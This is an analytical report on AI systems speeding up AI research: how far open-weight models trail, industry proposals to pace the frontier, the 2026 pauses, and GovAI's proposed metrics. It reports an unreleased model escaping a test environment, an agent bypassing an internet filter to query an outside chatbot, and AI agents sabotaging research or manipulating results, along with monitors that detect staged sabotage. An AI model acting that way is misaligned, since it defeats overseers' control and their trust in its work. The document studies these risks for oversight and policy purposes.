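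The dispute also shows that sellers have some influence over buyers. OpenAI had a clause that let it leave, and it returned under an agreement it considers safer. A seller could use a similar clause to make a rival report how much it uses purchased models in AI research. This influence is weak while other sellers will supply the same customer. For example, Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity when OpenAI proposed to leave.

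### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight developers don't have this influence after release. Epoch AI estimates that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by four months, slightly longer than the three-month average it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It randomly redrew the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and considered the open model to have plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher than the other model's.

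The six-month figure also fits the gap in scores better, which averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). The frontier has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so an 8-point gain takes about six and a half months.

Two of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data came out in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, and GLM-5.1, from Zhipu AI, scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored 159.4. GLM-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

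Other measures give broadly similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, the next model from Zhipu AI, matched the score GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis' index. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 9 points higher. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind on a test using photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

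Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point makes research about 9% more productive, so an 8-point gap could compound to about a twofold difference in productivity. If the best closed model makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the best open model would make them only about twice as productive.

The model used earlier can convert these uplifts into a pace of progress. If every developer has the same help, and labour and experimental compute matter equally, the field would advance at 1.6 times its normal pace with the closed model and about 1.25 times with the open one. Both figures are probably too high, because they are based on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. They still suggest that free models alone could noticeably speed up a field in which no open-weight developer had anything close to the best closed model.

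### How long one developer's safeguard lasts

The lag limits how long a safeguard at one developer can keep a given level of research assistance from everyone else. If a company stops all its customers from using a new model for AI research, other developers have to wait only until they can get equally good help elsewhere.

| Where other developers get equally good help | Available from | Delay due to the safeguard |
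|---|---|---|
| A closed rival two months behind, with no such restriction | 1 May | 2 months |
| An open model, at Epoch AI's main estimate | 1 July | 4 months |
| An open model, on Epoch AI's stricter test | 1 September | 6 months |
| An open model, if the true lag is twice the main estimate | 1 November | 8 months |

The first row may be the most realistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rival's closed model would usually arrive before an open-weight one. Open-weight models matter most if all the leading closed developers adopt the same restriction, because the restriction then works only until open-weight models catch up.

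The effect of the company not releasing its model at all is harder to predict. Open-weight developers might still reach the same level on 1 July if they work mostly from their own ideas and computing power. If they rely on distilling the newest closed models or copying their methods, withholding the model would slow them down too. Epoch AI's figure for the lag doesn't show which is the case, because the leading companies have so far kept releasing models that others could study.

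Open models don't weaken short safeguards much. Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Open models are unlikely to close a gap of several months in two weeks. The pause would give Anthropic's staff time to study the model even if an open model of the same quality came out on the fifteenth day. A restriction meant to last a year would be much less useful, because by then most developers could have downloaded a model as good as the restricted one.

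Longer delays reduce closed models' lead over open models. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If that model would have set a new record, and no other closed developer set one in the meantime, a four-month lead would shrink to about two and a half months.

A faster field would shorten all these periods unless the closed developers' lead in capability grew. If open models stayed 8 points behind while everyone's pace doubled, they would reach the closed models' current level in a little over three months instead of six and a half. A single developer's safeguards would then last half as long, during the period when they were most needed.

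### Why the public lag may mislead

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and the leading developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

*How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The last row of the table is based on that assumption. But the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because people who test Chinese models often run them through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these hosts may run the models less well than the developers would.

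Unreleased models matter more for research because a company's own staff can use them first. If a company uses a model for three months before release and an open model matches it four months later, other developers get the same help seven months after the company did.

Open models could catch up with publicly released closed models while falling further behind the ones closed developers use internally. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If all the closed developers did this, open models would soon match the best closed models available to the public. The lag would seem to disappear on Epoch AI's index, although researchers inside the closed companies might be working with better models every month.

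Parameters are also of limited use without chips. OpenAI's agents already put in more working hours than its researchers do, while a university group with the same model might have enough chips for only a few agents, and the agents' experiments need chips too. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. That is an offhand figure, and the difference must be far smaller for a large company such as Alibaba than for an individual. But it suggests that most people who download a model will get much less research out of it than a leading developer would.

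In one respect, the public lag overstates the delay for companies that make open models. Moonshot AI's staff can use a new Kimi model in research as soon as it works, perhaps months before anyone else can download it. These companies are among the most likely to turn AI assistance into better models, and METR's list of published frameworks includes none from the Chinese companies among them.

### The case for wide access

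Restricting access also carries risks. IFP warns that if AI speeds up research inside one leading company, the gap between the models its staff use and those available to the public could keep widening. The company could gain a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in cyberattacks and persuasion. IFP considers these risks speculative but plausible enough for governments to take seriously. Selling good models to competitors, or releasing their parameters, slows the growth of such a gap.

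Wide access also helps people who study AI safety. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in safety research. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. A comparison with two people on a single problem can't show how much AI helps safety research in general. But if the result holds for other problems, outside researchers without such models will fall behind the companies whose work they are trying to check.

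Unlike commercial models, open-weight models let these researchers examine a model's internal workings and change its parameters. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can withdraw a model it sells at any time. They can study dangerous behaviour without asking the developer's permission.

IFP in effect supports letting many people use capable models while making the models harder to copy. It wants the United States to extend its lead over foreign developers, protect model parameters from theft and make distillation harder. It also wants any slowdown of automated AI research to free up computing power and staff for spreading existing capabilities more widely.

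That position is easier to apply to medicine or accounting than to AI research. A request to make a training run more efficient may come from a safety researcher, a student or a competitor, and the answer is equally useful to all of them. A seller could check its customers' identities and approve some for research use, but well-known institutions would probably get approval more easily than independent researchers. A strict ban would do the least harm to the largest developers, which can use their own models instead.

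## Competition between developers and the 2026 calls to slow down

A developer that stops using its own models for research loses ground to every rival that keeps using theirs. Suppose four equal developers each get half their ideas from the other three, and AI triples research at all of them. In the spillover model used earlier, each then advances at 2.2 times its pre-AI pace.

If one of them stops, its own research falls to 1 and its pace to 1.6, as in the earlier example. Each rival now learns from two developers at 3 and one at 1, an average of 7/3, so its pace is 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7/3) = 2.0.

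| Developers that stop using AI for research | Pace of those that stop | Pace of those that continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2 |
| One | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Two | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Three | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| All four | 1.0 | – |

If one developer alone stops using AI, its rate of progress falls by 0.6, each rival's falls by only 0.2, and the frontier slows by just 9%. The incentive to continue is equally strong after others have stopped. If three developers have stopped, the fourth advances at 1.6 if it keeps using AI and at 1.0 if it stops too. Secrecy increases the slowdown for a developer that stops alone. If developers got only a fifth of their ideas from one another, the one that stopped would fall to 1.24 and its rivals only to 2.12.

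Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. The comparison holds only if the developers prefer the last row of the table to the first. Nobody gains on a rival in either row, so a company that mainly fears losing control of AI would choose the last, but one that mainly wants to sell better models would choose the first and so faces no dilemma.

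### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped this promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over a competitor, and that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. The four equal developers in the example have no lead over one another, so a policy like this would not require any of them to pause. In reality, the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and whether that is a significant lead is a matter of judgement.

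In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for staying near the front because a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes, however, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

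AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped promise among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, along with its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But rivals can't plan around decisions Anthropic hasn't made yet the way they could around a promise.

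### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's June report on AI building AI suggested that the leading laboratories should have a way to slow down or pause together. On 28 July, employees of those laboratories took up the idea in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

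The employees reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the request as preparation for future coordination, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, according to Fist and Khan of the think tank IFP.

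By September the companies' leaders were discussing a slowdown. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The next day Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

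Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

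His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

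Embedded evaluators come first because a developer that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk backed the call too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would not interrupt the feedback between AI and AI research, because a company could keep using the withheld model internally.

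Others rejected the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Indian Express also lists Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who disagreed. An agreement among three or four laboratories would therefore leave out at least one large developer, and those laboratories could not count on the government to bring it in.

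### What the companies have done since

The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees take part, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and the architecture of its models. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic may ask it to black out information in predefined categories.

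On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each assessor only the access its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

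Neither arrangement yet lets outsiders compare how fast the two companies are advancing. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish explained in a statement reported by NDTV that METR's measurement of Anthropic's acceleration is separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and began well before it. An evaluator with the same access at OpenAI could attempt the same measurement, but OpenAI has not announced such a measurement.

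The second step has produced proposals but no agreement on speed. OpenAI published its call for shared thresholds on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei called for a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI names neither a body to verify compliance nor a penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, the text-prediction score it proposed, but Pachocki concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to the programmer and blogger Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more worried about how far it gets ahead of people.

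Competitors can cooperate on narrower matters. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A common scale requires little of each company and doesn't change who is ahead, so it is weak evidence that the same companies could agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

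Developers kept releasing models during the calls to slow down. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei had indeed never proposed to stop training, but METR found no sign by late October that Anthropic's own progress had slowed.

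### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Individual developers did hold back some of their work in 2026, and governments forced two of the delays.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws |
| June–July | Anthropic | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks | US export controls |
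| By late July | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | Officials' concern about similar capabilities |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | An unreleased model's escape from a test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Work on security and alignment |
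| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate detection of misuse |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Concern about self-improvement |

OpenAI's pauses followed misconduct by its models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety in August after the escape. That pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to an agent that bypassed a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell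 whether others are doing the same.

No developer has said that a research-acceleration threshold triggered any of these pauses. The closest case is Anthropic's delay in pretraining, because the company announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus in late October, describing it as protection against theft of the model's parameters. Amodei later said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. METR had nearly finished its assessment by the time of the disclosure, so the acceleration may still have influenced the decision.

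The delay was also partial. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to security, monitoring and alignment, with more than 100 others to follow.

The 14-day wait addresses research automation directly. Anthropic announced it 20 days after the determination, as an experiment and a first small step towards a legal speed limit. It probably slows Anthropic only slightly. The company's ECI scores have recently risen by about 22 points a year, so a two-week delay leaves its researchers with a model about 0.8 points weaker than they could otherwise use. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the delay reduces a fourfold labour uplift to about 3.7-fold. In the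 spillover model, with labour and experimental compute equally important, Anthropic's pace falls from 1.60 to 1.58.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the loss of human control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted that voluntarily. Reece is more positive and thinks even 14 days would considerably limit the self-improvement loop.

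### Who would take the lead

The usual objection to a pause by one company or country is that careful developers would lose their lead to careless ones. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He has said that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

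The four-developer example gives a rough idea of how quickly a lead would disappear. If research moves at 2.2 times the pre-AI pace, a company three months ahead is ahead by 0.55 years of progress at the pre-AI pace. If it alone stops using AI for research, it loses 0.4 years of that lead each year, and its rivals catch up after about 16 months. If developers get only a fifth of their ideas from one another, catching up takes about seven and a half months.

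Suppose three careful developers stop together and a careless one, six months behind, continues. The careless developer advances at 1.6 while the other three still advance at 1.2, so it needs nearly three years to catch up, or about 15 months if only a fifth of ideas come from outside. These times are probably too long, because a follower can copy methods faster than a leader can discover them. The lead may also be smaller than six months. Freedom Bunker notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI published in November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

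The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite pause by one company but much weaker against a joint pause of a few months. Spillover also helps the careful developers, because the careless one slows from 2.2 to 1.6 when the others stop supplying it with AI-assisted ideas. Mowshowitz goes further than Amodei and believes the American lead is large enough to make China a manageable worry.

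Some critics think a company should stop whatever its rivals do. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The direct benefit would be small if the other developers carried on, as the 9% slowdown in the example suggests, so much of the case depends on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who was speaking for himself, takes a less absolute position in lectures he published with Wiblin. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to slow down more sharply later.

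### Antitrust and concentration of power

An agreement between AI companies to slow down together would reduce competition between them. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from restricting what they supply, and an agreement to delay better models could look like such a restriction even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also says that companies can and should set standards together without waiting for legislation, because laws take time to pass.

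When Zuckerberg used the word "cartel", he voiced a wider suspicion that the leaders want to protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal departments would write the rules and then shut others out of the market. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would control it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. These critics all have interests of their own, but if all four developers in the example stopped, the leader would keep its lead.

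How much a speed limit protects the leaders depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so under the same rule a follower could use a weaker new model for research immediately, which would help it catch up. A rule that required every developer to pay for audits and embedded evaluators would do more to favour the largest companies, since these expenses would take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget.

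Unrestrained competition could also concentrate power if one company automates its research first and its lead keeps growing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also calls for limits shared by all laboratories. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had defended both positions in September, when he warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few and backed shared standards and independent auditors. Competition and shared standards are compatible if the standards limit how quickly anyone may use new models to build better ones and leave rivals free to compete on price, products and safety.

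## GovAI's proposal for common measurements of AI research automation

Developers that agreed on a shared speed limit would need a common way to measure how far each had automated its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could be used for this. Most of the team worked on the paper at GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. They want companies to track how much of their research AI does, whether safety research speeds up as much as other research, and whether people can still oversee the process.

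### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Most existing benchmarks test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. Real projects also last longer than benchmark tasks and have vaguer goals. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, which inflates scores. In most benchmarks the model works alone, although researchers usually work with it. A rising score therefore shows that automation is getting closer, but not how much of a company's research is automated. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

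The tests also become too easy as models improve. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. According to METR, Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### The fourteen metrics

GovAI's metrics fall into four groups: experiments on models, surveys of staff, records of daily work, and facts about the organisation.

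| Group | Metric | How to collect it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks | Run benchmarks, such as replicating papers | Companies, outside testers |
| Experiments | AI compared with people and mixed teams | Give the same tasks to each group | Companies, research organisations |
| Experiments | Strength of oversight | Tell an AI to sabotage a test copy of the research system and count how often monitors catch it | Companies |
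| Experiments | Misalignment | Test models for deception, sabotage and cheating | Companies, outside testers |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Compare the compute needed for a fixed score from year to year | Companies, research organisations |
| Surveys | Productivity gains from AI | Question staff regularly | Companies, using outside surveys |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Add questions to the sign-off for training runs and releases | Companies |
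| Daily work | Researchers' time | Track activity with software | Companies, using outside software |
| Daily work | Defects in AI's work | Follow up random samples of code and analyses | Companies |
| Daily work | Subversion incidents | Monitor AI agents and log each attempt | Companies |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers | Use personnel records | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles |
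| Organisation | Compute by use | Label the jobs on each computing cluster | Companies, or outsiders using spending estimates |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | Use company accounts | Companies |
| Organisation | What AI may do without approval | Compile the permissions that teams give to AI | Companies |

Chan and colleagues also want governments to confidentially collect four of these measurements: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how compute is divided among uses, and the capital share.

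### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory makes 1,000 code changes a week that need a careful check, and its staff check 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100. AI agents then raise the number of changes to 5,000, while better tools let staff check 1,500. The gap grows to 3,500, even though staff check more code than before. If the agents made few enough mistakes that only a fifth of the changes needed a check, the gap would disappear.

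Human review may already be falling behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

GovAI doesn't offer a single formula for the gap. Its metric on defects measures the gap most directly, because it records how many errors AI-produced work contains and how closely people reviewed that work. If defects become more common while review stays the same, the need for oversight has probably grown. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if companies also relied on AI for more of their high-stakes decisions at the same time. The gap could widen at a company that is progressing well below its speed threshold, so tracking the gap could reveal a danger that the threshold misses. But the gap describes one company's internal process and doesn't measure the speed of the field.

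### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is the percentage of a company's research spending that goes to compute:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over people's work, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, a capital share of 80%. If it replaces half its staff with AI agents that cost $0.5 billion to run, the share rises to 8.5/9.5, or 89%. But if it keeps all its staff and spends another $8 billion on larger training runs, the share rises to 16/18, also 89%. A breakdown of compute by use would help distinguish the two cases.

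Companies' figures are fairly easy to combine if each reports dollar amounts. An analyst can divide the companies' total compute costs by their total research spending, whereas averaging their percentages would give a start-up as much weight as Google. Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research could make the accounts more comparable.

It is hard to tell from the capital share whose AI a company uses. If the agents in the example came from a rival, the company would pay $0.5 billion for them. Its capital share would be 89% if it recorded that payment as compute, but only 84% if it recorded it under other costs. It could therefore make its research look less automated by changing its bookkeeping. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the metric that would also count the human labour in a company's supply chain, which could include the staff of a rival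 that sells it AI. That version would come closer to measuring the field, but it would also require the suppliers' accounts.

### Researchers' time

For this metric, software would sort what researchers do on their screens into categories. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, and others cover work with AI, such as giving instructions to an agent or reviewing its output. The company would report the average share of time researchers spend on each. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be strong evidence of automation.

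Tracking software can't record what people think about away from their desks, and employees may object to it on privacy grounds. The metric could also mislead once automation is far advanced. If agents no longer needed supervision, researchers would spend less time instructing and reviewing them, and the company could appear to be using less AI.

Companies that used the same software and categories could combine their results, weighted by number of researchers. The software could also record whether an employee was using the company's own model or a rival's. That would make the metric one of the few that could reveal purchased assistance, but GovAI's list of categories doesn't include the distinction. A company could improve its figures by relabelling the review of AI-written code as ordinary debugging.

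### Attempts by AI to subvert research

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a hidden flaw in code or manipulating test results. Companies would record what the system did, which model was involved, how they detected the attempt and how much damage it did or could have done. They would also judge whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

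Anthropic's monitoring figures show how much a count depends on definitions. Mint reports that in August one system analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Anthropic could therefore report 21,000 events for the month if it counted blocked decisions, or a little over 200 if it counted transcripts that reached a person, and many of these events may have had nothing to do with subversion.

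A company that doesn't monitor its agents would report no incidents, so a company can lower its count by monitoring less carefully. GovAI's tests of oversight could partly correct for this. Suppose one company's monitors catch 80% of staged sabotage and another's catch 20%. If the first detects 40 real incidents and the second detects 10, both probably had about 50. This correction assumes that real sabotage is as easy to catch as staged sabotage, which may not be true.

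Each record names the model, so the metric could reveal that a rival's model was involved in an incident, but not how much that model had contributed to the company's progress.

### Combining the other metrics

Most of the remaining metrics have similar weaknesses.

| Metric | Can figures from several companies be combined? | Does it reveal use of a rival's model? | How could a company improve its figure without changing its practice? |
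|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | They can be compared if the tests and set-up match | No | Publish only favourable results |
| Compute efficiency | Yes, with shared tests | No, but it includes gains from rivals' ideas | Choose tests that give a convenient trend |
| Productivity surveys | Only if the questions match | Only if the survey asks | Change the wording |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Only if companies list the same decisions | Only if the survey asks | Describe AI's advice as background analysis |
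| Defects in AI's work | Only if "defect" and "review" mean the same everywhere | Only if labels name the model | Search less hard for defects |
| Number of researchers | Yes, if job categories match | No | Move staff to product teams |
| Compute by use | Yes, if the categories match | No | Relabel computing jobs |
| Permissions given to AI | They can be compared but not added | Only if the list names models | Keep strict rules but grant routine exceptions |

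Compute by use also misses AI research help that one developer buys from another, even when both developers' reports are added together. If OpenAI sells Astra to SpaceX for AI research, OpenAI records the computation as a service to an outside customer, and SpaceX has no internal use of its own chips to record.

Staff surveys need more than identical wording. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying employees who understand exactly which kind of uplift the survey measures (faster work or more assistants, for example), even if they aren't a representative sample. It also warns that people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

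### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs this way, is too general for studying AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a much more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, running systems, includes monitoring training runs, keeping computing clusters working and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It rated each task on the 0-to-5 scale that Anthropic later used for its R&D Automation Index.

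An invented example shows why companies need shared definitions. Three companies each report the share of their research they have automated. Company A counts the share of its code that AI wrote. Company B counts the tasks that AI leads (level 4 or higher on Epoch AI's scale). Company C counts the tasks in which AI does at least large chunks of the work (level 3 or higher).

| Company | Share it reports | Tasks at level 3 or higher | Tasks at level 4 or higher |
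|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The reported average of 60% doesn't measure anything, because it mixes lines of code with two different kinds of task. The reported figures also suggest that A has automated the most and B the least, when the reverse is true. If B adopted C's definition the following year, its figure would rise from 30% to 90% and the average would rise to 80%, even if nobody had changed how they worked.

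The shares that Anthropic has published for itself, from 26% to more than 90%, differ as widely for the same reason.

A shared list would let companies publish ratings for the same tasks in the documents that accompany new models. Epoch AI also suggests using the list to survey researchers and to classify records of how they use AI. Companies would still have to agree on how to weight each task. If company A did eight times as much research as either of the others, AI would lead 13% of the three companies' combined work, not 20%. The ratings also don't show whose AI did the work, although a company could easily add that to each entry.

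Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects the list to change. Future AI systems may do research in ways that don't resemble people's work, so a list of human tasks could miss important changes.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't show how fast the field is moving. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate most tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the pace. If that activity takes a tenth of the time, then by Amdahl's law research can speed up at most tenfold. Automating the last tenth would remove that limit, but raise the share of automated work only from 90% to 100%.

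### Prediction scores as a common measurement

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a measurement that doesn't depend on how much of their research is automated. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the same kind of curve for Anthropic's models.

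The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's main test uses its private codebase, and some text is easier to predict than other text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models differ in how they divide text into units, called tokens. Suppose one model divides a passage into 25 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another divides it into 20 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both models predict the whole passage equally well, because 25 × 0.8 and 20 × 1.0 both equal 20, even though the second model's average looks worse. Developers could make their scores comparable by reporting a score per character on a shared set of unpublished texts.

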